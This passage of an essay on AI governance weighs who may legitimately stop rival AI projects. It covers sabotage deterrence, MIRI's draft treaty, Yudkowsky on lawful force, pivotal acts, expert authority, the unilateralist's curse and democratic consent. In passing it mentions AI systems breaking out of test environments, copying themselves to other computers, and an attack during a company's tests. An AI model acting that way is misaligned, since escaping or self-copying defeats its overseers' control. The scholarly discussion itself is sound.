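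In this scheme the enforcer claims no authority. Hendrycks and colleagues predict what frightened states will do and advise them on how to do it less dangerously. A state might give in to the threat without accepting that its rival had any right to make it. A state that carried out the threat would need some legal ground, perhaps the plea of necessity. It would also be judging its own case, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The most fearful government would set the limit for everyone, because any one rival could end a project it found intolerable.

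It is unclear what level of risk should count as intolerable. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to stay close to that figure. They fear that states in a race would accept a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI. But nobody can measure the risk from a training run as precisely as Compton's threshold requires, so a government that applied it literally could find grounds to sabotage almost any frontier project.

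Nuclear deterrence also relied on each side being able to recognise an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that leads to superintelligence might look like one that leads to a better office assistant. A government could easily sabotage a harmless commercial model or fail to notice a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves class setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear test of success and need constant attention.

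*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence promising because it slows both sides, whereas a race would speed them up, but identifies several weaknesses. Threats of sabotage could escalate into military conflict. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other interference, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. The paper also considers it implausible that deterrence could halt progress permanently.

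Developers have good reasons to protect their projects against sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to improve security so that terrorists can't steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, but defences that keep out thieves will also keep out some saboteurs. They propose that governments agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want states to make their data centres more transparent and to tell each other in advance how they would escalate. Deterrence would then need much of the negotiation and openness it was supposed to make unnecessary. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), treats the likelihood of such a regime and ways to make it more stable as questions for further research.

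### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

In 2022 Yudkowsky assigned the decisive task to whoever built AGI first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares looked to governments instead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft treaty for a moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a much fuller draft by a team at MIRI, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans everyone, including its own members, from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

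The coalition would restrict training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

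To prevent secret training, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and inspect any large cluster of them. A cluster could go unmonitored if it was no larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years at top speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small business could keep its machines without posing much of a threat.

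Limits on computing power would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the threshold for monitoring. The draft agreement therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would punish researchers who broke the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in the field, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last.

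Scher and colleagues also consider whether better defences could make the halt unnecessary. A reader of Critch's post had asked whether the first safe AGI might protect people with vaccines and deterrence, without shutting anybody down. If defence could keep pace with attack, the case for overruling developers would be much weaker. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have a dangerous head start. The reply is plausible for biology, but it is a judgement about technologies that don't exist yet.

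An Executive Council, initially including only the United States and China, would govern the coalition. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The head of that body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This resembles the short-lived emergency powers that Ackerman proposed. The restrictions as a whole have no such time limit and would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Either superpower could block a decision to relax them.

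The council could invite other countries to join its discussions, but they could not vote unless it admitted them as members. These countries would have to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours if the council demanded it. The United States and China would formally have the same obligation, but each could block an inspection of its own territory because inspections require the council's consensus. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all of the coalition's information and letting each run its own intelligence effort against the other.

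### What happens to a country that refuses

Scher and colleagues don't think a deal between the United States and China would be enough. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere did. So the agreement would also have to apply to countries that haven't signed it. They expect nearly all states to join once they understand the risks, partly because members would get security and access to AI infrastructure.

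A country that stayed out of the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members could spy on it, impose sanctions and refuse visas to its citizens. If it still tried to build superintelligence, they could take further steps to disrupt the work. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

A country of ten million people that declined to join might have 1,000 H100 chips and want to train a model in its own language. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The coalition would then presume that the country was trying to build something that could kill everyone. The country's government could reply that a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it, and that two foreign powers had chosen the limit. The coalition would answer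 that a superintelligence built there would kill people everywhere, so the country's sovereignty can't settle the matter. That answer is good if a model of that size is dangerous, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that they set the limit low for that reason. The country would be restricted as a precaution, without having had any say in the limit.

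They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and suggest working toward the agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence between states.

### Lawful force and private violence

Any agreement of this kind ultimately depends on force, and Yudkowsky has said so more bluntly than most. His 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, called for a worldwide ban and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of war. Some critics took this as disguised incitement to violence, and he answered them in April 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

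Yudkowsky's answer depends on the difference between the predictable force of law and private violence. A taxpayer knows that nobody will arrest her if she pays what she owes. The force behind tax law comes from a short list of known sources, whose rules she can learn and obey. Private violence might come from anyone, and she may be unable to avoid it. He concedes that predictable force can still be very unjust, as when peasants have to hand over two thirds of their harvest, but he thinks most people are right to consider the distinction important.

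He wants any use of force against AI projects to be predictable. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, he says, the great powers should state plainly that they would destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. The explicit warning is meant to make the strike unnecessary. He argues that wars have often started because one government failed to understand what another would do, and cites a view that Hitler misread Britain's polite diplomatic warnings over Poland in 1939.

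Yudkowsky also argues that private attacks would not work. If one company were attacked, the others would continue the race, just as they would if Altman closed OpenAI. On his view of the danger, stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. He thinks only a ban that applies everywhere could help, and that only states can impose one.

This practical argument applies to an attack on a single company, which would be useless, but not to an act that stopped every project at once, which is what he had described in 2022. The argument about predictability does apply to such an act, because nobody could learn the rules of a secret pivotal act or avoid it by obeying them, and it would come from a private group with no licence to use force. This argument is also stronger because it holds whether or not the violence would succeed.

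Deterrence by sabotage only partly meets Yudkowsky's standard. States can announce which projects they would attack, but covert interference works because the victim doesn't expect it. The MIRI draft comes closer to the standard because it includes published limits and a procedure for settling disputes before anyone takes protective action. But the country with 1,000 chips could predict everything the coalition would do without having had any part in making the rules.

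### Whoever can stop every rival can also rule them

A state that acquired the means to disable every data centre in a neighbouring country to prevent superintelligence could also use the threat to get better terms of trade or to silence a critic who lives there. The neighbour would find such demands hard to refuse if its hospitals and banks ran on AI. As people depend more on AI, a state that can switch it off comes closer to being able to govern them.

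The objection is most serious for the pivotal act, because the project that carried it out would own the only advanced AI left. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They also warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow. A company in the same position seems no less of a threat.

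Soares accepts much of this. He thinks it would be wrong for a small group to decide how the future goes, and he asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had fixed their morals permanently. He argues that the group should remove the immediate danger and then leave the larger questions to a process that allows for moral progress. People could take their time choosing that process once no one was about to destroy the world. He is fairly confident that the group would give up its power, because anyone competent enough to carry out the act safely is likely to see the danger of keeping it, and because the serious researchers he knows take equality and moral humility for granted.

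Outsiders have little reason to rely on Soares's assurance, since he belongs to the circle whose character he is vouching for. A Roman dictator who gave up his office returned to a city where the Senate and the other magistrates were still in place, but after a pivotal act there might be nobody strong enough to make the group hand over power. Even a well-intentioned group would have to choose how the future gets decided. A reader objected beneath Soares's essay that no procedure for this is neutral, so whoever picks one influences the result. One vote for each person and one vote for each country, for example, could lead to very different futures. The reader thought this was acceptable as long as people admitted it, but the small group would still be making one of the most important decisions itself.

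Deterrence spreads the power to stop AI projects among several states, and none of them can rule the others while all remain vulnerable. Smaller countries get much less protection. Hendrycks and colleagues want the major powers, who would presumably decide which states count as "small pariah states", to keep advanced chips away from those states and from terrorists. The balance would also fail if one state could protect its own projects and still sabotage everyone else's.

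The coalition has a better defence, because it would ban superintelligence for its own members too. An enforcer that gives up superintelligence itself has less to gain from stopping its rivals. It would still have a great deal of power, and Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give everyone else time to prepare.

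That comparison assumes that somebody succeeds in making superintelligence obedient, which Scher and colleagues don't expect to happen in time. They accept the risk of tyranny mainly because they think the alternative may be extinction. People who doubt that forecast have much less reason to accept that risk. Lawfare, discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, judged its central thesis still unproven and dependent on three open questions. If Lawfare is right, the draft would create new surveillance powers now to protect against a danger that may never arrive.

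One way to limit abuse is to require several parties to agree before anyone uses the power. Suppose, for illustration, each member of a council would support a justified shutdown 90 per cent of the time and an abusive one 20 per cent of the time. A two-member council that must agree unanimously would approve 81 per cent of justified shutdowns and 4 per cent of abusive ones. A five-member council under the same rule would approve almost no abusive shutdowns, but only 59 per cent of justified ones. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can respond faster. If they are right that a single failure could kill everyone, missing about two in five justified shutdowns would be intolerable.

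The calculation also assumes that the members decide independently. The United States and China might well do so when one wanted to act against the other. They would be less independent if both stood to gain from keeping a third country weak, and the vetoes in the draft would then not protect that country.

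## The argument from expertise, and how far a small group can trust its own judgement

Anyone who wants to stop another developer must first judge that its project is dangerous enough to stop. In an epidemic, most people would leave such a judgement to doctors. A health officer who understands how a disease spreads can close a market, even if the traders think she is exaggerating. The argument from expertise is that AI should be treated the same way. Some people understand much better than others how an AI system could escape control, and a mistake might be irreversible, so those people should decide which systems companies may build.

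The comparison is weaker than it looks because expertise alone gives neither the officer nor the surgeon their authority. The officer can close the market because a legislature gave her that power, which a professor who knew more about the disease would not have. The surgeon has no similar legal power, and his right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A defender of the argument has to explain why knowing more would by itself give anyone a right to be obeyed.

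### When obeying helps people do what they should

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the strongest explanation in *The Problem of Authority*, where he defends the "service conception", on which an authority must serve the people under it. Its main test is whether a person would act better on the reasons she already has by obeying than by deciding for herself. *The Service Conception* lists this test as one of several conditions. Raz also requires that getting the decision right be more important than making it oneself, which is why a well-informed stranger can't choose somebody's husband.

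Raz's test is useful to an enforcer because the reasons it covers include duties to other people. Viehoff (2016) sets out the argument in *Authority and Expertise*. Everyone has reason to take permissible means of meeting moral requirements, such as respecting other people's rights. Following someone who judges those requirements more reliably is one such means. So a person who judges less reliably has reason to follow the expert instead of her own opinion.

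Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is wrong one time in five about whether a training run is safe, and a safety institute is wrong one time in twenty. The developer already has a duty not to expose strangers to a serious chance of death. Obeying the institute would help it meet that duty more often.

But Raz's test applies to one person and one subject at a time. He accepted that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's authority over drug safety. A frontier developer that knows its own models better than any outsider could claim the same exemption, and the most capable developers, whose mistakes could do the most damage, would have the best case for it.

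An enforcer can reply that even a well-informed developer may do better under a common rule, because the rule also binds the rivals whose competition tempts it to skip tests. This is a good reply, but it bases the enforcer's authority on its ability to bind everyone, which a body of mediocre experts might also have. Viehoff distinguishes a duty to obey someone because she is an expert from a reason to appoint experts to offices that have authority on other grounds. The health officer holds such an office, but an AI company that declares itself the best judge of its rivals' models does not.

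Viehoff leaves aside whether expertise can also justify coercion. A developer might be wrong to ignore the institute even if nobody had the right to cut off the developer's supply of chips for doing so.

### Being right does not make anyone the boss

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, rejects the inference that expertise gives someone authority over others. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy, and his answer to a would-be ruler who knows best is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

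Estlund's main example is religion. If one religion were true, and knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, its followers could rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt it. He thinks a justification for political power has to be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He excludes the objections of people who are crazy or vicious, but counts some mistaken objections. Even if atheists are wrong about the pope's access to God's will, Catholics may not coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

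The argument also applies to worldly experts. In 2006, Estlund debated this in Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more say over policy. Estlund argued in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* that even if economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it. Caplan responded in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a much better claim to power than "because there are more of us". Estlund had already granted in *On Bosses* that a majority bosses people too and that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that knowing best makes them legitimate.

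Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better which those are, and that these people might be more accurate than any democratic procedure. His own theory also relies on knowledge, because if only fairness mattered, governments could replace elections with coin flips. A developer therefore can't use his objection to show that the experts are wrong about AI or that their warnings don't matter.

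Estlund also argues that a person who refuses an authority may still have a duty to obey it if refusing would be wrong, an idea he calls normative consent. An enforcer could say that a developer would be wrong to refuse inspections when its models endanger billions of people. But Estlund adds that normative consent does not by itself permit coercion, which an enforcer needs.

Estlund's theory also depends on a line between qualified and unqualified opinions, and Viehoff notes that critics doubt there is a principled way to draw it. In AI the line is sometimes clear. Someone who refuses to look at any evidence of danger might not qualify, but a researcher who has studied the evidence and considers catastrophe unlikely surely does. As long as such researchers exist, an enforcer cannot meet his standard by pointing to its own superior understanding.

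His objection is weaker in an emergency, because the right to act then comes from the danger, and expertise only helps someone recognise the danger.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

Viehoff's own objection, which doesn't rely on any test of qualified opinions, is that an expert is useful only to people who can tell that she is one. If a citizen is as bad at picking experts as he is at answering the question himself, deferring to the expert he picks won't make him more reliable. Viehoff argues that in a divided society, citizens usually either have no reason to defer to an expert or have reason to defer to different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody.

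In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge between experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias and past record. All five are available for AI, but none works very well.

Outsiders usually can't check a technical argument, but they can notice which side answers objections and which avoids them. This takes patience, and it can mislead them because the better debater may not be the better scientist.

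Counting experts helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. A hundred disciples who repeat a guru's opinion add almost nothing to it. Many frontier researchers have worked at the same few companies, and many of those who fear extinction belong to the same small community. Surveys also find wide disagreement among AI researchers.

Credentials don't settle the matter either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun has long dismissed the idea.

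Bias is a serious problem because the people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that sells it, and many of them own shares in it. Even an honest employee whose savings depend on the next model has a reason to find comforting evidence more convincing. Employees may also lose money by speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. Critics of AI have interests too. A safety researcher may depend on donors who already believe in the danger, and a company that warns about AI may gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A warning is most convincing when it costs the speaker money, but outsiders can't always tell whether it does.

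Goldman puts the most hope in track records. A layperson can't follow the calculations behind a predicted solar eclipse, but he can see whether it happens. Anyone can check some predictions about AI in the same way, such as a researcher's prediction that models will soon break out of their test environments. But nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and a forecaster who is good at predicting test scores may be no good at predicting whether people will lose control of AI.

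Outsiders therefore have better reason to trust experts on narrow, checkable questions than on whether to stop AI development. For example, a specialist who reports that a model copied itself to another computer can show the logs, but she has no comparable proof that the world should wait ten years for the next model.

### When safety rules concentrate power

Even experts whom everyone trusted could do harm if they controlled too much. In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that a purely technical approach to safety was inadequate. They said that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide for everyone which risks and harms matter. An engineer may be the best judge of how likely a model is to fail, but she has no special knowledge of how much risk people should bear for the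 sake of a new medicine.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard (2023) feared that safety rules would produce a new ruling class. He was responding to a proposal for standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Many of the people who wrote the proposal had connections to OpenAI and Google. Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a pen or a computer, can never be made incapable of misuse. A regulator that insists on safe models will therefore let the public use only a restricted service, while the companies that run it keep the full version. If AI becomes very powerful, the few people with full access could become more powerful than any state. Others would try to steal the models or get themselves appointed to the licensing board, which might become the most powerful body in the world.

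Howard would regulate how people use AI, particularly in areas such as medicine, and leave its development alone. He argues that a model only calculates numbers and can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 counts against this, because it happened during a company's own tests. Howard could answer that giving a model tools and a computer to run them on already counts as using it. But then regulators would have to supervise what happens inside AI companies before any product exists, which is much of what he wanted to avoid.

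His worry about concentrated power is still valid despite this difficulty, but it applies to some forms of enforcement more than others. A licence that only three companies can afford gives them an advantage they wouldn't get from a ban that also binds the enforcer, like the one in the MIRI draft.

Steingrüber and Baum's *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) looks for a compromise on who should choose the values that AI systems follow. They argue that if anyone could prove certain values were correct, the proof would justify imposing them. Nobody can, so people look to democratic procedures for the missing justification. But Steingrüber and Baum aren't convinced that a public vote is enough. The usual mathematical argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes that voters judge independently and are more often right than wrong, and a committee of experts could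 use the same argument to justify its own decisions. The paper leans towards combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

Under a combined approach to enforcement, specialists might estimate the chance that a training run will end in disaster, and a public body might decide what chance is acceptable. Specialists would then not set the limit, but they could still skew their estimates. A specialist who thinks the limit is too lax could report a 3 per cent risk as 6 per cent.

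### The unilateralist's curse

Even experts who are honest, well informed and free of financial interest have reason to distrust their own judgement if each can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide the risks are too great. The twentieth is more optimistic, goes ahead, and changes the climate for everyone.

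The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. If many bidders estimate what an oil field is worth, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated it. If any one of several parties can do something risky, the party that does it is likely to be the one that thinks most highly of the idea. Bostrom and his co-authors mention Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits on his Australian land in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them and hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

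Let *V* be the true value of an act to everyone, negative if the act does more harm than good. Each party estimates *V* with random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

A party then acts only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 15.9 per cent of the time. It refrains the other 84.1 per cent of the time. If *N* parties judge independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.841 multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that somebody acts is

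1 − 0.841^*N*.

The chance that at least one party makes a large mistake is 16 per cent with one party, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. It rises because more parties could make the mistake, though no party is more reckless or less competent in a larger group.

If the five parties vote, a harmful act goes ahead only if at least three of them make the same mistake at once. That happens about 3 per cent of the time.

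Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, agrees with the mathematics but doubts that the curse does much damage in ordinary life. A chemist can safely propose a doubtful new drug, because later trials are meant to catch the dangerous ones. He expects the curse to be worst for rare disasters, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies, because society hasn't yet built protection against such mistakes. He points out that future AI combines all three.

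### When everyone makes the same mistake

The calculation assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic for people who have read the same papers and worked for the same companies. In the table below, the true value is still −1, but the errors can be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 means roughly that half of the variation in each party's error comes from something all the parties share.

| Correlation between errors | One party acts | At least one of five acts | At least one of ten acts | A majority of five approves |
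|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 58% | 82% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 54% | 11% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated judgements weaken the unilateralist's curse, because ten people who think alike are less likely to include someone who makes an unusual mistake. But correlation also makes voting less useful, because a majority vote among five people with identical errors is no more reliable than one person's judgement.

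A shared bias is worse still. Suppose that owning shares leads all five developers to overrate every training run by one unit, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Each would then approve a run with a true value of −1 half the time, and so would a majority of them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas note in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that such optimism is a separate problem from the curse, since it could mislead even a party acting alone. Enforcers who had frightened one another could share the opposite bias, and voting among themselves wouldn't correct that either.

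A reader commenting on the online essay *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that people should form their own opinions without pressure to conform, because only independent opinions are worth combining. They should still consult the combined view before doing anything important. A group that punishes dissent to prevent rash action would lose the benefit of voting.

### How to act less rashly

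Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which well-meaning people who can each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest several ways to follow it.

The parties can share what they know. If the five in the example averaged their independent estimates and acted on the result, they would approve the harmful act only about 1 per cent of the time, which is even better than a vote. But they may not know who the others are, they may still disagree after talking, or the information may be too dangerous to share.

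A party that can't talk to the others can raise its own standard for acting by asking what it should believe if it turns out to be the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when acts vary in value as widely as the parties' errors in judging them, each of four parties should act only if it estimates the act's value at above 1, instead of above zero. The chance that someone carries out an act worth −1 then falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, while an act worth +1 would still happen about 94 per cent of the time.

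*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* takes this further with game theory. Suppose fifteen scientists can each publish a paper that is as likely to be harmful as useful, and each scientist judges it correctly 75 per cent of the time. If they all act on their own judgement, a harmful paper will almost always be published. A perfectly rational scientist would see that her choice matters only if the other fourteen don't publish, and that their decision not to is evidence against publishing. Even when she thought the paper useful, she would publish it only about 15 per cent of the time. If all fifteen reasoned this way, the essay's formulas imply that a harmful paper would still be published about 43 per cent of the time, and a useful one would stay secret about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would get either kind of paper wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so the scientists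 should vote if they can.

People can also agree to let someone else decide, even if they privately disagree with the decision. In the model, even leaving the decision to the tallest person would help, because one judge has fewer chances to make an error than five. Bostrom and colleagues prefer that people defer to existing laws and institutions, or hold a vote. If a vote is impossible, each party can ask itself how a vote would have gone. They warn that national law may not help with a global danger, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

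An enforcer planning something secret has few of these options, because it can't share its plan or put it to a vote. It can require more evidence before it acts, or imagine how others would vote, but it would be deciding alone how cautious to be.

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* objects that this caution would have prevented much good. Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, didn't wait for a majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may support the objection. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. But people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and the public, which had no access to the papers, might have voted for the leak.

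The 2013 version of the paper also warns that conformity helps powerful groups stay united. If mafia bosses each deferred to the others, their cartel would last longer. AI companies that all waited for one another's approval might build fewer dangerous models, but an employee who likewise waited for others' approval might never report a dangerous one.

### The developer who builds and the enforcer who stops it

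A frontier developer that builds alone fits the model of the unilateralist's curse well. If several companies could train a system and most hold back because they think it is too dangerous, the one that goes ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. It should become less confident when it notices that nobody else is willing. A developer that understands the harm to others and goes ahead for profit isn't an example of the curse, but the public is no safer.

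An enforcer that acts alone has the same problem in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues show that the mathematics is identical when any one party can spoil a good project, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Rival states that can each sabotage a training run are in the same position.

Both errors can occur together. Suppose five developers could each start a training run, and other parties may be able to stop it. Everyone wants what is best for the world, and their estimates of a run's value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The table extends the earlier calculation to a harmful run worth −1 and a useful run worth +1.

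| Who can stop the run | Harmful run goes ahead | Useful run goes ahead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 58% | nearly 100% |
| One party | 9% | 84% |
| Any one of five parties | under 0.01% | 42% |
| Five parties, by majority | 2% | 97% |

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to restrain developers who can build alone, but not a reason to let every worried party restrain them. A single enforcer prevents most harmful runs. Five independent enforcers, any of whom can stop a run, prevent nearly all harmful runs but also stop more than half of the useful ones. Requiring a majority of the five to agree prevents most harmful runs while letting most useful ones go ahead.

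Someone who thinks a harmful run would kill everyone might still prefer to let any one of the five stop a run. Losing half of the useful runs would seem minor by comparison, especially if the developers could try again after another month of tests. This reasoning works for short delays but not for a pivotal act or an attack that could start a war, because then the enforcer's mistake could be as irreversible as the developer's.

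A majority vote is the obvious way to check a small group's judgement, but someone has to decide who votes. If only frontier developers vote and most of them oppose a safety measure, the enforcer will lose. Their opposition would be good evidence against the measure if they were voting for what they thought was the common good, but much weaker evidence if they were protecting their sales.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project can be skewed, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. In AI, those people would include researchers who turned down jobs at frontier companies and investors who chose not to fund them. A vote among the companies would exclude these people, along with nearly everyone else the models might harm.

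There is also a case for excluding some parties from a vote even though they could act. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries voting on a climate project when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. It may be unfair to let that country influence the others when it won't follow the result itself. Similarly, a developer that would ignore a vote against its training run has a poor claim to take part in that vote, and so does an enforcer that would sabotage the run even if it lost the vote.

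## The argument from democratic consent

Enforcing a safety rule does not become undemocratic because most frontier developers oppose it, since nobody chose those companies to decide how much risk everyone else should run. Even if nine of the ten leading developers opposed a rule, a parliament that imposed it would be no less democratic than one that sets exhaust limits most carmakers dislike.

But the enforcer may have no democratic mandate either. Nobody elected a company that cuts off its rival's computing power, for example. The company may believe that the public would approve, and opinion polls may support that belief, but a favourable poll doesn't give it the authority to enforce. Under the argument from democratic consent, an enforcer must answer to the people who bear the risk, so anyone who makes the argument has to say who those people are.

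### Everyone whom a decision might affect

Many political theorists answer that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces this idea's appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. He restated it in *Democratically Binding* (2011) as the view that the vote should go to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He made it this broad because who is affected can depend on how the vote turns out. Allowing a dangerous training run might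 kill a farmer in Kenya, while refusing it would hardly affect him. If only people affected by the final decision could vote, nobody would know whether he was eligible until the vote was over.

Goodin rejects the rival view that democracy is only a way for existing communities, taken as given, to make decisions. He argues that, on this view, nobody could object on democratic grounds to a country where only a few people had the vote.

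A developer that trains a dangerous model on its own authority does badly by Goodin's test, because only a few executives and investors take part in a choice that might affect eight billion people. The lone enforcer does no better. When it cuts off its rival's computing power, it consults none of the people it affects, including the rival's staff and customers, patients who might have had a new medicine sooner, and anyone retaliation would hurt.

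A month's delay leaves the decision open, so the people it affects could still make it later. A model that escapes human control leaves them nothing to decide, and so does an enforcer that destroys every rival's chips. The principle of democratic consent therefore gives an enforcer some reason to impose a delay while a public body decides, but not to make the decision itself.

Goodin accepts that his version leads to a single worldwide electorate voting on everything. He thinks including people whom a proposal doesn't affect does no harm, because their votes would be more or less random and cancel out. He also concedes that such a democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about strangers. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that his is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't do its original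 job of drawing boundaries between electorates. This is a difficulty for AI because, if everyone should vote on everything, every existing legislature falls short, and the principle can only be used to rank them roughly by how many of the affected people each one represents.

It is also unclear whether everyone should have an equal say. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö notes that some theorists want equal influence for all, while others want influence in proportion to what each person has at stake. Proportional influence would help developers in a dispute over a month's delay, where they stand to lose a lot and most people very little, but not in a dispute over extinction, where everyone stands to lose their life.

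People not yet born have a great deal at stake and can't vote. Goodin suggests appointing guardians for them, as courts do for children, and says a guardian needs to know the ward's interests and be willing to put them first. People who fear extinction often speak for future generations, and an enforcer might claim to be the guardian of those generations. But courts usually choose someone close to the ward, and an AI company is no closer to future people than anyone else.

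*Defining the demos* proposes another approach, limiting what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving them a vote. A person may run her own life as long as she doesn't injure others, and the same could hold for a group. On this view, strangers don't need a vote on a developer's business plan, but the developer may not injure them. Applying this rule would be easier than holding a world election, but someone must still decide how large a risk of injury is too large, and that can't be the developer alone.

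### A standard for bodies that no world electorate chose

No world election on AI is likely soon, so a usable standard has to judge enforcers' legitimacy without one. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes such a standard for bodies that make rules and penalize violations, such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council.

They first reject some simpler tests of legitimacy. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto, and a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. A global democracy isn't feasible, because the world has no political structure to support it and no public that regularly debates shared questions. The consent of democratic states is a better test but still not enough. Staying out of the WTO would badly hurt a weak democracy, so its consent is barely voluntary. Officials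 make many decisions with little control by voters, and people in undemocratic states have no part in the consent.

Buchanan and Keohane therefore keep democratic consent as a strong presumption and add further criteria. Two hypothetical cases help to show how these criteria work. In the first, five companies that own most of the world's data centres refuse to rent them to any developer that won't let outsiders test its models. In the second, twelve democracies enforce the same rule by passing matching laws that ban the sale of AI chips to any such developer.

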